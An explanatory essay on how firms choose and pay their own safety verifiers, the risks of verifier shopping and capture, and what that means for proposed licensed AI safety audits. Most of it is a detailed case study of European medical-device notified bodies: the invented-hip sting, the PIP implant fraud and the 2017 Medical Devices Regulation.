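# Verifier shopping and capture in licensed third-party AI safety audits

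## How companies choose their own safety verifiers, and what can go wrong

Third-party verification enforces safety rules by having a private organisation, instead of a government inspector, check whether a firm complies. The state sets a goal or standard, licenses organisations to check firms against it, and requires firms to hire one (or, in voluntary schemes, rewards them for doing so). The firm normally picks and pays the organisation. A verifier, in the general sense, is any private organisation that checks a firm's safety under a government licence, designation or registration. An engagement is its contract to check one firm.

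In *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (2012), the legal scholar McAllister defines the "third party" as an outside auditor or consultant whom the regulated firm pays. In *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that firms also pay their verifiers in imported food, children's products, medical devices and workplace electrical equipment. In Europe, makers of medical devices hire "notified bodies" to certify their products, and shipowners everywhere hire "classification societies" to survey their ships.

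Lawmakers are now applying this arrangement to artificial intelligence. California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the usual name in US laws and bills for private AI verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme and that a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. The essay's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

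### Why governments use private verifiers

The case for private verification starts with a shortage of government inspectors. The Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States in 2006, or about 1.3 percent, according to figures McAllister collected. Over one ten-year period, the number of facilities under the Clean Water Act doubled while state enforcement budgets stayed about flat. If every firm must hire a verifier, every firm is visited regularly, and the firms pay for it.

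The savings can be large. Before Massachusetts brought third parties into its hazardous-waste clean-up programme, the state agency estimated that it would need 519 staff without them and 324 with them. In 2005 it had 165. (That could mean an efficient programme or a thinly supervised one; a headcount can't settle which.)

Private firms also hold much of the expertise, because companies have long hired outside inspectors to check their own plants and their suppliers'. McAllister adds that a company may talk more openly to an inspector who cannot fine it, and that a regulator can probably remove an incompetent verifier more easily than it can dismiss an incompetent civil servant.

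The argument from expertise is stronger for AI, and Hadfield and Clark (2023) make it at length in *Regulatory Markets*. (Gillian Hadfield is an academic; Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a scheme would regulate.) They argue that legislatures cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with the technology. Governments have mostly left the details to technical standards organisations, but many of those details are choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation, and the organisations are not accountable to voters.

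Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would set the required outcome, such as a limit on how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Licensed private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving it, perhaps with software that automatically samples the bank's transactions, and the government would audit the regulators on their results. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield imagined a government overseeing perhaps 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

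Other advocates prefer a voluntary scheme. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers of the most capable models opt in, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with those models. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, also promotes an opt-in scheme, and argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate entities. This rule is sensible, but it leaves open who chooses the tester.

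Oversight of verifiers depends heavily on whether the government can measure outcomes. Card fraud happens every day, so a regulator can count it and compare one verifier's clients with another's. A rare catastrophe produces almost no data until it happens, which is too late to prevent the harm. For such risks, the government has to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to do without.

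McAllister also worries that an agency that stops inspecting will stop learning how its rules work in practice, and may eventually know too little to supervise the verifiers it relies on. Another objection, this one of principle, is that deciding whether a firm has broken the law takes a lot of discretion, which perhaps only public officials should exercise. Both objections would apply even if the state picked every verifier, but shopping and capture become much worse when firms choose and pay their own.

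### Verifier shopping

Verifier shopping means choosing or changing verifiers to get a more lenient verdict. A firm collects verdicts, or early hints of them, then uses the favourable one and conceals the rest. Every verifier involved may have done careful, honest work. Sometimes the firm leaves before a verdict is reached. An engagement that either side ends before a verdict is called a withdrawn engagement, and it leaves no refusal on file.

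Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, compare rating shopping to an exam that students can retake while reporting only their highest score. In a small example with invented numbers, 300 of 1,000 products are unsafe. Every verifier passes a safe product with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Verdicts are independent, so one verifier's mistake about a product doesn't make the next verifier more likely to repeat it.

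With one attempt per product, verifiers certify 300 × 0.2 = 60 unsafe products and 700 × 0.9 = 630 safe ones. So 60 of the 690 certified products, or about 9%, are unsafe.

If each firm can instead approach up to five verifiers, stop at the first pass, and keep the refusals secret, an unsafe product fails all five audits with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and passes one with probability 0.67. About 202 unsafe products then reach the market alongside nearly all of the 700 safe ones, so the unsafe share rises to 202 ÷ 902, or about 22%.

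| Attempts allowed (invented numbers) | Unsafe products certified | Safe products certified | Unsafe share of certified products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| 2 | 108 | 693 | 13% |
| 3 | 146 | 699 | 17% |
| 5 | 202 | 700 | 22% |

With unlimited attempts, everything would eventually pass, and the unsafe share would reach 30%, the same as with no checks.

A flat ban on second attempts would also keep out some safe products. Verifiers refuse 310 products at the first try, and 70 of those are safe, so some firms that go elsewhere after a refusal are correcting a mistake. The harm comes from keeping refusals secret. Of the 1,000 products, 300 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4 unsafe ones would be refused twice and then certified, against 700 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.3 safe ones. If the regulator knows about both refusals, the chance that such a product is unsafe is therefore 38.4 ÷ 44.7, or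 about 86%. The chance is 43% after a single refusal and 9% for a product that passed first time. A regulator who sees only the certificate cannot tell these cases apart.

The assumption that verifiers err independently is a strong one. If all verifiers run the same tests and make the same errors, a firm gains nothing by shopping, and the unsafe share stays at 9% however many verifiers it visits. If errors coincide completely for half the products and are independent for the other half, five attempts bring the share to about 16%. Correlated errors therefore protect against shopping, but they also make mistakes harder to catch. If every verifier makes the same errors, the 60 unsafe products that the first one approves would also be approved by all the others, including any verifier the regulator sends to double-check.

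Verifiers may also differ in strictness, and a firm that knows which one is most lenient doesn't need five attempts. Suppose four of the five pass unsafe products with probability 0.1 and the fifth with probability 0.6, which keeps the average at 0.2. If every firm goes straight to the fifth, it certifies 180 unsafe products and 630 safe ones. The unsafe share is again about 22%, but the certified firms have no earlier refusals to disclose. Counting past refusals would therefore identify firms that search by trial and error but miss those that already know which verifier to choose.

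Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of credit ratings shows when people who rely on certificates can allow for these problems. In the model, a company buys ratings of an investment project from agencies that are truthful but sometimes wrong, and investors fully understand the company's incentives. If investors can see which agencies the company approached, they assume the worst about any rating it withholds, so the company publishes every rating and the bias disappears. If they can't see this, they can't tell whether a missing rating was bad or was never ordered. They then pay less to allow for the bias and are right on average, but some bad projects still get funded. Unlike investors, people injured by an unsafe product can't allow for the risk by paying a lower price.

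In the model, agencies also have a motive to keep the contacts secret, because a second rating is worth buying if companies can hide a bad one, and agencies can then charge more for it. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring companies to disclose the preliminary ratings they had obtained, but it never adopted the rule.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of rejection?*, argue that certifiers conceal the names of rejected applicants partly because applicants want to avoid the stigma. In their model, mandatory disclosure helps sellers, but its effect on buyers is ambiguous. A safety regulator is in a better position than a buyer because it can treat a refusal as a reason to re-examine the product without publishing anything.

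### Capture

Capture happens when a verifier or regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it checks. Capture changes the judgement of whoever is checking, whereas a company that shops for a verifier only chooses among existing judgements. It also happens in government agencies, and Clark and Hadfield mention lobbying, overlapping professional networks and dependence on information from industry as causes. They add that a private regulator that sells its services may help AI companies cheat on the government's goals.

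Companies can most obviously influence their verifiers through fees. Food suppliers often want the cheapest certificate available, so Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, argue that auditors who want their business have a reason to be less rigorous. Stricter verifiers can lose clients. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 report that the rating agency Moody's saw its share of commercial mortgage deals fall from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards. Shopping contributes to capture in this way because a company that can easily switch verifiers can threaten to leave. The pressure is greater when the verifier also does consulting work for the company, since a strict verdict can then lose the verifier both contracts.

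Access matters more in AI than in most industries, because an outside evaluator often needs things that only the developer can supply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI when it investigated an incident involving one of OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That figure gives an idea of what an evaluator would have to find elsewhere if a developer withdrew its help, and many evaluators are small organisations, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The free credits are not evidence that METR softened its findings.

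The hope of a job with the client may also influence a verifier's employees. California's greenhouse-gas programme, which McAllister treats as the most rigorously regulated of its kind, requires verifiers to report any employee who takes such a job in the year after the work ends.

A simple inequality describes the incentive for a verifier who weighs it up deliberately. Leniency pays when

q × V > d × L

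where q is the chance that strictness loses the client, V is the value of the client, d is the chance that someone detects the leniency, and L is the verifier's loss if that happens. With invented numbers, let q = 0.5, V = $20 million and L = $100 million. Strictness then costs the verifier $10 million on average, and leniency costs it d × $100 million. The chance of detection has to exceed 10% before leniency stops paying.

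That threshold moves a lot with the assumptions. If consulting work doubles the value of the client, it rises to 20%. A small verifier that has only $25 million to lose needs a 40% chance of detection to stay honest, because no penalty can take more than it has. Delay has a similar effect: if the loss comes ten years later and the verifier discounts the future at 7% a year, $100 million shrinks to about $51 million in present terms and the threshold nearly doubles. (These variations are as invented as the rest.)

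McAllister finds that the record of financial auditing gives little support to the usual reply, which is that reputation makes L very large because a verifier can't sell verdicts nobody trusts. The auditor Arthur Andersen went out of business after its client Enron collapsed in 2001, so the loss can be total, but that risk was not enough to stop it from accommodating Enron. The benefit of pleasing a client is immediate and certain, while the penalty is distant and may never come.

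Much capture is unintentional. McAllister draws on research into why honest accountants approve bad accounts. Ambiguous standards leave room for a convenient reading, auditors come to identify with the client, and people who review someone else's figures are more accepting than people who work out their own. An auditor who sincerely believes a lenient verdict isn't weighing the fee against the risk of punishment, so the threat of punishment won't do much to change the verdict.

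### Rotation, assignment and back-checks

McAllister expects independence to be somewhat easier to protect in regulatory schemes than it has been in financial auditing, because a regulator can write and enforce rules for verifiers. Several of the proposed rules affect different parts of the inequality.

Rotation rules require the verifier, or the person leading its work, to change after a set period. California's greenhouse-gas programme makes firms change verifier at least every six years, to keep verifiers from growing too comfortable with a client. Rotation lowers V, because the verifier can't expect to keep the client for decades, and it interrupts habit. But it doesn't stop shopping. If the firm picks the replacement, it can use each required change to look for a lenient verifier, and the rule gives it a respectable reason for leaving the last one.

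Under assignment, a regulator or a lottery picks the verifier. The firm can no longer shop, and the verifier no longer loses the client by giving a strict verdict, so q falls towards zero if the firm also has no say in later assignments. South Korea already assigns auditors to a small share of companies, according to *The PCAOB as Third-Party Payer* (2019), an article on whether the US audit regulator should do something similar. Firms can still offer verifiers other inducements, such as jobs. Assignment also removes some of the appeal of private verification, because verifiers have less reason to compete on skill when good work wins them no clients.

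A back-check is a second inspection of the same firm to test whether the first report was true. It raises the detection rate, d. In the invented example, a regulator that back-checks one report in five and exposes 60% of the lenient verdicts it checks reaches a detection rate of 12%, just over the threshold. If it back-checks only one in ten, the rate is 6% and leniency is still profitable. The second inspector also needs better access than the first, or different tests, because otherwise the back-check may only repeat an honest mistake.

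## European medical devices: choosing a certifier under the old directives

From the 1990s, a medical device maker could choose among dozens of private certifiers across Europe, and approval from any one of them let it sell across the whole European market. These conditions were close to ideal for verifier shopping. It is hard to establish how much shopping took place, mainly because refusals were secret.

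The main law was Directive 93/42/EEC of 1993, which covered most devices, from sticking plasters to artificial hips. (Two other directives covered diagnostic tests and powered implants such as pacemakers.) The EU adopted a stricter replacement in 2017.

### The route to market

*HC 163 Regulation of medical implants*, written evidence that the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) gave Parliament in 2012, sets out the steps a manufacturer followed.

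1. The manufacturer worked out its device's risk class. Class I was the lowest (sticking plasters), followed by IIa (dental fillings), IIb (X-ray machines) and III (hip replacements and heart valves).
2. If the device was in class I, the manufacturer certified it itself. For anything riskier it hired a notified body. It could choose any body in any member state, as long as the body's designation covered that kind of device.
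3. The manufacturer also chose among several forms of assessment, which looked at its quality-control system, its production process or the device type itself. For a class IIb implant, the notified body typically inspected the factory and read a sample of the technical files. For a class III implant it also had to review the file for each product, including matters such as sterilisation and labelling.
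4. Once the notified body was satisfied, the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and could sell it throughout the EU without further controls.
5. The notified body normally came back every year to check that the factory still complied.

No public authority had to approve a device before it went on sale, and the notified body had a lot of discretion. For example, a manufacturer needed clinical evidence for a new implant, but it could often use studies of a similar device instead of testing its own. The notified body decided whether the two devices were similar enough. According to the MHRA, many implants reached the market without any new clinical investigation.

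Each national authority designated and supervised the notified bodies in its own country. The European Commission's *Impact assessment on the revision of the regulatory framework for medical devices* (2012) counted 78 bodies in August 2011, designated by 24 European states, Turkey and Australia. Six were in the UK, where the MHRA audited their files and sent staff to watch their assessors at work. Other countries did not have to supervise in the same way. The Commission called the directives' minimum requirements for notified bodies "very vague", and a handbook national authorities had written to supplement them had no legal force. Since a certificate from one country was valid in all of them, a strict authority could not protect its patients from devices certified under lax supervision elsewhere.

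Manufacturers paid the notified bodies directly. A certificate cost between €2,750 and €50,000, with further charges for annual checks, according to *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release from the medical journal *BMJ* carried by Medical Xpress.

If a notified body refused a device, the manufacturer could try another one, and the refusal stayed confidential. Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, called this ridiculous in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Wednesday 6th March 2013* (2013). A surgeon or patient could not tell from the CE mark whether another body had already refused the device.

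The MHRA defended the use of private bodies on practical grounds. By a typical estimate, Europe had more than 400,000 different devices on the market, and the agency argued that notified bodies could specialise and add staff as demand grew, which the public sector could not. It thought the system had worked well and needed strengthening, but it reported general concern about how much notified bodies varied in performance.

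### The invented hip

In 2012 the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the system by trying to buy approval for a dangerous hip implant that did not exist. Reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and invented a large metal-on-metal hip called the Changi TMH, based on one that its maker had recalled in 2010. Their dossier even disclosed that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body.

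The reporters took the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations. Only four raised concerns about it, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a site that covers device safety. The BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012), writes in *Undercover action* that the reporters then submitted the dossier to one body, which was happy with the design and said it would approve the hip subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit.

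Other accounts mention two approvals. Newcastle University (2013) describes provisional approval in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic, and Miller told the Commons that bodies in both countries had been willing to approve the hip. Most likely, the reporters applied formally only in Slovakia, where Mesh Medical Device News Desk says they paid for document processing, and got an encouraging answer from the Czech body without a formal application. Either way, nobody issued a certificate.

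In these meetings, an official at ITC, a Czech notified body, said the body was on the side of manufacturers and "not on the side of patients". An employee of a Turkish body described certification as a money-making business in which bodies lowered their standards to attract more work. One staff member acknowledged that notified bodies differed in how they approached certification. A Hungarian body said its clients rarely, if ever, failed, and a representative of a Slovakian body in Hong Kong boasted that he had never had an application rejected, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations*.

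Some bodies were also willing to help with the application. The rules banned notified bodies from consulting directly for the companies they assessed, but EVPU, in Slovakia, said it would "cross the line" and give advice. In South Korea, the reporters met three legally separate companies under one umbrella organisation. One did notified-body work across Asia, and the other two sold advice on entering the European and other markets. Newcastle University adds that the Czech body's fee depended on whether it approved the application. Such a fee gives the verifier a reason to approve the application even if the client isn't considering another verifier.

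In response to the newspaper's account, ITC said it had complied with the law and EVPU declined to comment, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. SGS, whose Budapest office had also met the reporters, said its technical review would have found the problems with an all-metal hip and refused the CE mark. The reporters never tested that claim. SGS may well be right about its own review, but the body that received the dossier had already accepted the design.

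The sting has other limits. The reporters approached 14 of 78 bodies, and there is no sign that they picked them at random, so four out of 14 is not an estimate of the share across Europe that would have objected. People also exaggerate in sales meetings. A notified body may have a low refusal rate because it sends weak files back for more work until they are good enough to pass. And because the manufacturer was fictitious, the investigation cannot show how often real ones behaved this way.

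A manufacturer could have found a lenient notified body by asking around. The bodies competed on price, speed and promised rates of success, so a company could learn a lot about them before applying to any, and it would have no refusals to hide. Mesh Medical Device News Desk says that the law already forbade approaching several bodies at once, but Miller described a ban on simultaneous applications as something the Commission was still proposing. Either way, such a ban would do little to stop companies from requesting quotations from several bodies.

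Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, replied to the newspaper in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*. It said the system had met its objectives but needed to be better implemented, partly because the number of notified bodies had almost doubled since it began and devices had become more complex. Its members agreed to accept strong, harmonised government supervision and made a previously voluntary code of conduct compulsory. The roughly 30 members issued most of the EU's certificates, but the code did not apply to lenient bodies outside the association.

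### The PIP breast implants

In the other scandal of those years, a notified body failed to notice a fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, told its certifier that it filled its breast implants with medical-grade silicone, but for years it used cheaper industrial silicone in many of them. Up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 40,000 in the UK and 30,000 in France, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014).

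An unusually high number of ruptures led French health authorities to investigate, and they recalled the implants in March 2010. (France later advised women to have them removed as a precaution. An EU scientific committee concluded in 2014 that there was no convincing evidence to justify removing intact ones.)

PIP's notified body was part of TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group, and a French company in the same group carried out the inspections. TÜV relied on documents and assurances from PIP to check its quality system and product design, and audited the factory periodically. It did not sample or test the implants. Team-NB's director told the trade publication Clinica that notified body staff typically spent two or three days a year on such an audit (Yeo, 2015, *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector*).

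PIP also worked to deceive the auditors. It falsified its accounts, used the approved gel while they were in the building, hid the barrels of the other gel and gave its staff strict instructions. Much of this depended on knowing when the auditors would arrive, and TÜV announced its visits, as notified bodies generally did. The directive allowed unannounced visits, but the Commission found that notified bodies had not been making them.

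PIP is a case of weak surveillance rather than verifier shopping. The company kept its certifier and lied to it, and the certifier's surveillance gave it no reason to leave.

### Whether TÜV should have caught the fraud

The French courts took a decade to settle this question. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held both TÜV companies liable to distributors and patients. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015. Yeo reports TÜV's own summary of the ruling, which says the appeal judges accepted that the directive did not require a notified body to take samples or run tests. It says they also accepted that TÜV could not have discovered the switch whatever it had done, because PIP hid it thoroughly and TÜV had no right to search the premises.

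Meanwhile a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had sued TÜV in Germany. She had received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, and PIP was by then insolvent (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). The German courts asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body.

The EU court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the devices' end users, but left to national law whether those users could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Defective medical devices*).

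After that ruling, TÜV's liability depended largely on whether it had seen any warning signs. In 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed the Aix judgment and sent the case to Paris for a new appeal, according to the case summary in Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In May 2021 the Paris court held TÜV partly liable and rejected many of the individual claims. TÜV's lawyer objected that the judgment contradicted both the EU court and an appeal ruling from Versailles a few months earlier, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

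The Cour de cassation resolved the conflict in four decisions on 25 May 2023. TÜV had failed in its duties of inspection, prudence and vigilance, as quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. The court held in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) that when there are signs that a device may not comply, a notified body must check the devices, check raw-material purchase records, or visit unannounced.

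The Paris court thought TÜV should have spotted the inconsistencies in PIP's materials accounts during an audit in November 2004. Comparing purchases with output can reveal this kind of fraud without searching the factory. To use invented figures, a company that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved product, the other 20 tonnes came from somewhere else.

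TÜV did win a point about dates. The Paris court had blamed TÜV's failings for the CE mark on PIP's implants from April 2001 to March 2010, but it had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation (2023) called this a contradiction and quashed that part of the judgment.

Two more rulings went against the certifier, on 31 January and 5 June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, they held that a certifier can be liable when it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect.

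TÜV has always maintained that the notified body's legal role was never meant to protect against deliberate fraud, and that it could not have detected this one with the means it had. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the French findings about the materials accounts, but the first is stronger. A two-day audit of paperwork will miss a lot of competent fraud, and the EU court's ruling allowed a notified body that saw no warning signs to investigate no further. The problem with this rule is that a verifier that looks less closely will see fewer warning signs. The French courts reduced this problem by asking what TÜV should have noticed as well as what it did notice.

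Team-NB's director had a separate objection, about money. If notified bodies had to pay for their clients' frauds, she argued, the insurance they needed would threaten their survival. The sums can certainly be large. After the 2018 ruling, a lawyer for PIP victims multiplied 400,000 patients by €15,000 each and arrived at €6 billion, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. (This was his estimate of what the case might be worth. The Paris court's rejection of so many claims suggests that the real total will be much lower.)

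The slow pace of the French courts weakened liability as a deterrent. Eighteen and a half years passed between the 2004 audit and the 2023 decisions. At the previous section's discount rate of 7% a year, a loss that far off counts for less than a third of its full value. TÜV had already lost once in 2013, so some of its costs came sooner, and the courts faulted it for a lack of vigilance rather than deliberate leniency. But another verifier tempted to go easy on a client could conclude that any damages would come many years later.

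### What inspectors found after 2012

The PIP scandal led governments to look harder at the notified bodies. In February 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed on a plan to tighten controls without waiting for a new law. National authorities acted first, and by the end of that year nearly all the countries with notified bodies for high-risk devices had reassessed them and confirmed their designations. At least eight of those countries imposed corrective measures or narrowed what a body could certify, and one body asked to give up its designation.

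From early 2013, teams of Commission inspectors and officials from other countries began assessing notified bodies together with the national authorities that supervised them. The scheme was voluntary at first. By May 2014 the teams had assessed at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any.

The assessors found between five and 20 failures to meet the requirements at every notified body they examined. In about half of the countries, some of the failures were major. The most common problems were poor evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and inadequate sampling of the files for medium-risk devices. Weak clinical review is particularly serious in a system where the notified body decides whether a new implant needs a clinical study.

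In the serious cases, national authorities temporarily suspended notified bodies or restricted what they could certify, and some bodies had to reassess every certificate they had issued. One lost its designation completely. Several others stopped work during 2013 before any joint assessment was announced. The Commission gives no reason, but they may have expected to fail or decided that the business was no longer worth the trouble.

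The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) made assessments of this kind compulsory before a country could designate a notified body. One of the first five ended with the rejection of a new applicant. The European Commission's *PIP Action Plan* concludes that the assessments helped countries to interpret the rules in the same way. The Commission was evaluating its own programme, but the findings support its conclusion. Mixed teams found faults wherever they looked, just after national authorities had confirmed nearly all of their designations.

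The inspectors also asked about unannounced audits, which had been widely discussed since PIP. Of 22 notified bodies assessed in the year to February 2014, only five had carried out any. Another 14 had written the right to do so into their contracts, terms or certificates but had never used it. About half the member states had been asking their notified bodies to make such visits since 2012, while others were waiting for the Commission to issue a formal recommendation.

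Under the September 2013 recommendation, notified bodies were to make random unannounced visits, check purchases of raw materials against production where substitution was a risk, and rotate their auditors. By April 2014, all 42 notified bodies at a meeting in Brussels had procedures for unannounced audits or were finalising them, and most had begun trials or real visits.

Competition may partly explain why notified bodies were earlier reluctant to make unannounced visits. A body that visits unannounced while its rivals give notice is offering clients a less appealing service at the same price. Once every body has to make such visits, clients can't avoid them by switching. But the timing also fits another explanation, that notified bodies may simply have been waiting for instructions.

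### How much shopping there was

Together, the inspections, PIP and the impact assessment show that manufacturers had the opportunity for verifier shopping, but neither the inspections nor PIP measures how much of it occurred. National authorities and manufacturers both reported significant differences in how thoroughly notified bodies worked, and the notified bodies acknowledged them. Still, a notified body's only fault may have been careless work, and its clients may have chosen it because it was nearby or spoke their language.

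The impact assessment includes one case in which a notified body's weakness affected competition. Manufacturers of a new type of catheter complained to the Commission that a notified body had assessed their competitor's products poorly. After a long investigation, the member state responsible withdrew the body's designation for that type of device because the body had not shown that it was competent to assess such devices. Rivals can be useful informants, since they understand the product and lose sales to anyone who gets an easy certificate. But the Commission does not say why the competitor had chosen that notified body, or whether another had turned the competitor down first.

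British MPs came closer to alleging verifier shopping outright. In UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012), the science committee said there was evidence of manufacturers seeking approval in the countries with the least stringent regimes. According to IMechE, the British engineers' institution, the committee's report also described manufacturers who had a product rejected by one notified body and then approved by another. This would be a clear case of verifier shopping if the second body was wrong.

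Miller told the Commons a few months later that "we simply do not know how widespread the problem is", and he blamed a lack of transparency. He also said the committee had heard no criticism of the UK's own notified bodies, only concern that those in other countries might have lower standards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a British inquiry would hear mostly from people who dealt with British bodies.

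Evidence is missing on how many manufacturers changed notified body, why they changed, and what happened to their devices afterwards. The Commission's reports on notified bodies don't include this information. A count alone would be hard to interpret for these years, because some manufacturers had to change when their notified body closed or lost part of its designation. A more useful study would compare devices that moved after a refusal, or during a difficult assessment, with similar devices that stayed with the same notified body. If the devices that moved later had more recalls, that would be good evidence of harmful shopping.

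The MPs asked for a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to any notified body in the EU, whether or not it led to a completed application. That breadth matters because the reporters with the invented hip learned what they needed from requests for quotations, which a register of formal refusals would have omitted.

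## European medical devices: the 2017 rules against shopping and their cost

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), replaced the old directives. It requires manufacturers and notified bodies to disclose refused and withdrawn applications, which is part of the record the British MPs had wanted. Requests for quotations still go unrecorded, and manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

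The Regulation took full effect in May 2021, during a severe shortage of notified bodies. A manufacturer that has to wait a year or more for one certifier is unlikely to try several, so it is hard to tell how much the disclosure rules alone reduced shopping.

### What the Regulation requires

Article 53 contains the main rules. A manufacturer may apply to any notified body whose designation covers its type of device, but it may not apply to another body at the same time for the same assessment. It must declare whether it has withdrawn an application to another body before that body decided, and give information about any earlier application that another body refused.

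When a manufacturer withdraws its application before a decision, the notified body must also inform all the other notified bodies through EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. A manufacturer therefore can't hide a withdrawal just by leaving it off its next application.

Article 58 applies when a manufacturer ends its contract with one body and signs with another for the same device. The manufacturer and the new body must agree on the handover, and the old body joins the agreement "where practicable". The agreement must set the dates when the old certificates lapse and the new body takes over, and the last serial or lot number for which the old body is responsible. It must also cover the transfer of documents and how long the manufacturer may keep using the old body's identification number. Team-NB's *Transfer Agreement* (2022) is a standard contract for such moves.

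These terms make clear who is responsible for each device. But they don't have to include the reason for the move or any problems the old body found.

The rotation rules apply to individual auditors, not to the notified body. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, and the body must rotate the rest of the team "at appropriate intervals". This should limit familiarity between auditors and clients, but the body keeps the client and its fees whoever leads the audit. The rules also set no minimum period before a lead auditor can return.

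Several other provisions address what the reporters with the invented hip implant heard in sales meetings. A notified body may not suggest in its advertising that its assessments are quicker, easier or less strict than a rival's. It may not sell advice to the manufacturers it assesses, or have links with an organisation that does. It may not tie its managers' or assessors' pay to the results of assessments.

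An assessor who used to work for a client must also wait three years before assessing it. The section on independence has no equivalent rule for assessors who leave to work for a client, although the prospect of such a job is a more obvious reason to be lenient.

### What a second notified body would learn

Suppose a company called Calder has designed an artificial knee, a class III device. In January it asks three notified bodies for quotations. Before quoting, each body must confirm that the product is a medical device and determine its class, but none has to tell anyone that Calder asked. Calder can compare their prices and perhaps gauge how demanding each would be.

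Calder applies to body A in March. In October, A's reviewers object that most of the clinical evidence comes from studies of another knee implant, which they don't think is similar enough. They expect to refuse the certificate, but Calder withdraws its application in November before they do.

Body A must now report the withdrawal in EUDAMED, where other notified bodies and the authorities can see it. Article 53 sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require Body A to explain why Calder left.

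When Calder applies to body B the following January, it must declare the withdrawal. If it doesn't, B may still find the entry. Calder can plausibly say that A was too slow. But B can require any information it needs for a proper assessment, so it can ask Calder for A's findings, and a careful body would. Asking A directly may not work, because A's staff are bound by professional secrecy, with exceptions for public authorities but not for rival bodies.

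B may then certify the knee if the evidence satisfies it. That could be the right decision, since A may have been mistaken. National authorities have more power to investigate, because each can demand the full file from the notified bodies it supervises. However, Article 53 doesn't require them to act when they see a withdrawal.

| What Calder does | What notified bodies and authorities can see in EUDAMED | What the public can see |
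|---|---|---|
| Asks for quotations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Withdraws before a decision | The withdrawal | Nothing |
| Waits and is refused a certificate | The refusal | The refusal |
| Moves a certified device to another body | The end of the old certificate and the new certificate | The same |

The difference between the second and third rows gives a manufacturer that expects to fail a good reason to withdraw first. Surgeons and patients would then see only the later certificate from B.

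All of this also depends on notified bodies using EUDAMED, which they didn't have to do for the Regulation's first five years. The part for notified bodies and certificates had been available for voluntary use since 2021. In November 2025 the Commission declared it ready and made its use compulsory from 28 May 2026. Until that date, a second body had to rely heavily on the manufacturer's own declaration.

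### Supervising the notified bodies

Disclosure rules can't catch a manufacturer that goes straight to the most lenient notified body, so the Regulation tries to bring all notified bodies up to the same standard. It builds on the joint inspections introduced after the PIP scandal.

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to its national authority, which reviews the application and sends a preliminary report to the Commission. The Commission then appoints a team, normally of three experts, one from the Commission and two from other member states. The team studies the documents and visits the applicant together with the national authority. The applicant must correct any failures they find. Finally, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national experts, makes a recommendation, and other governments have 28 days to object to a designation.

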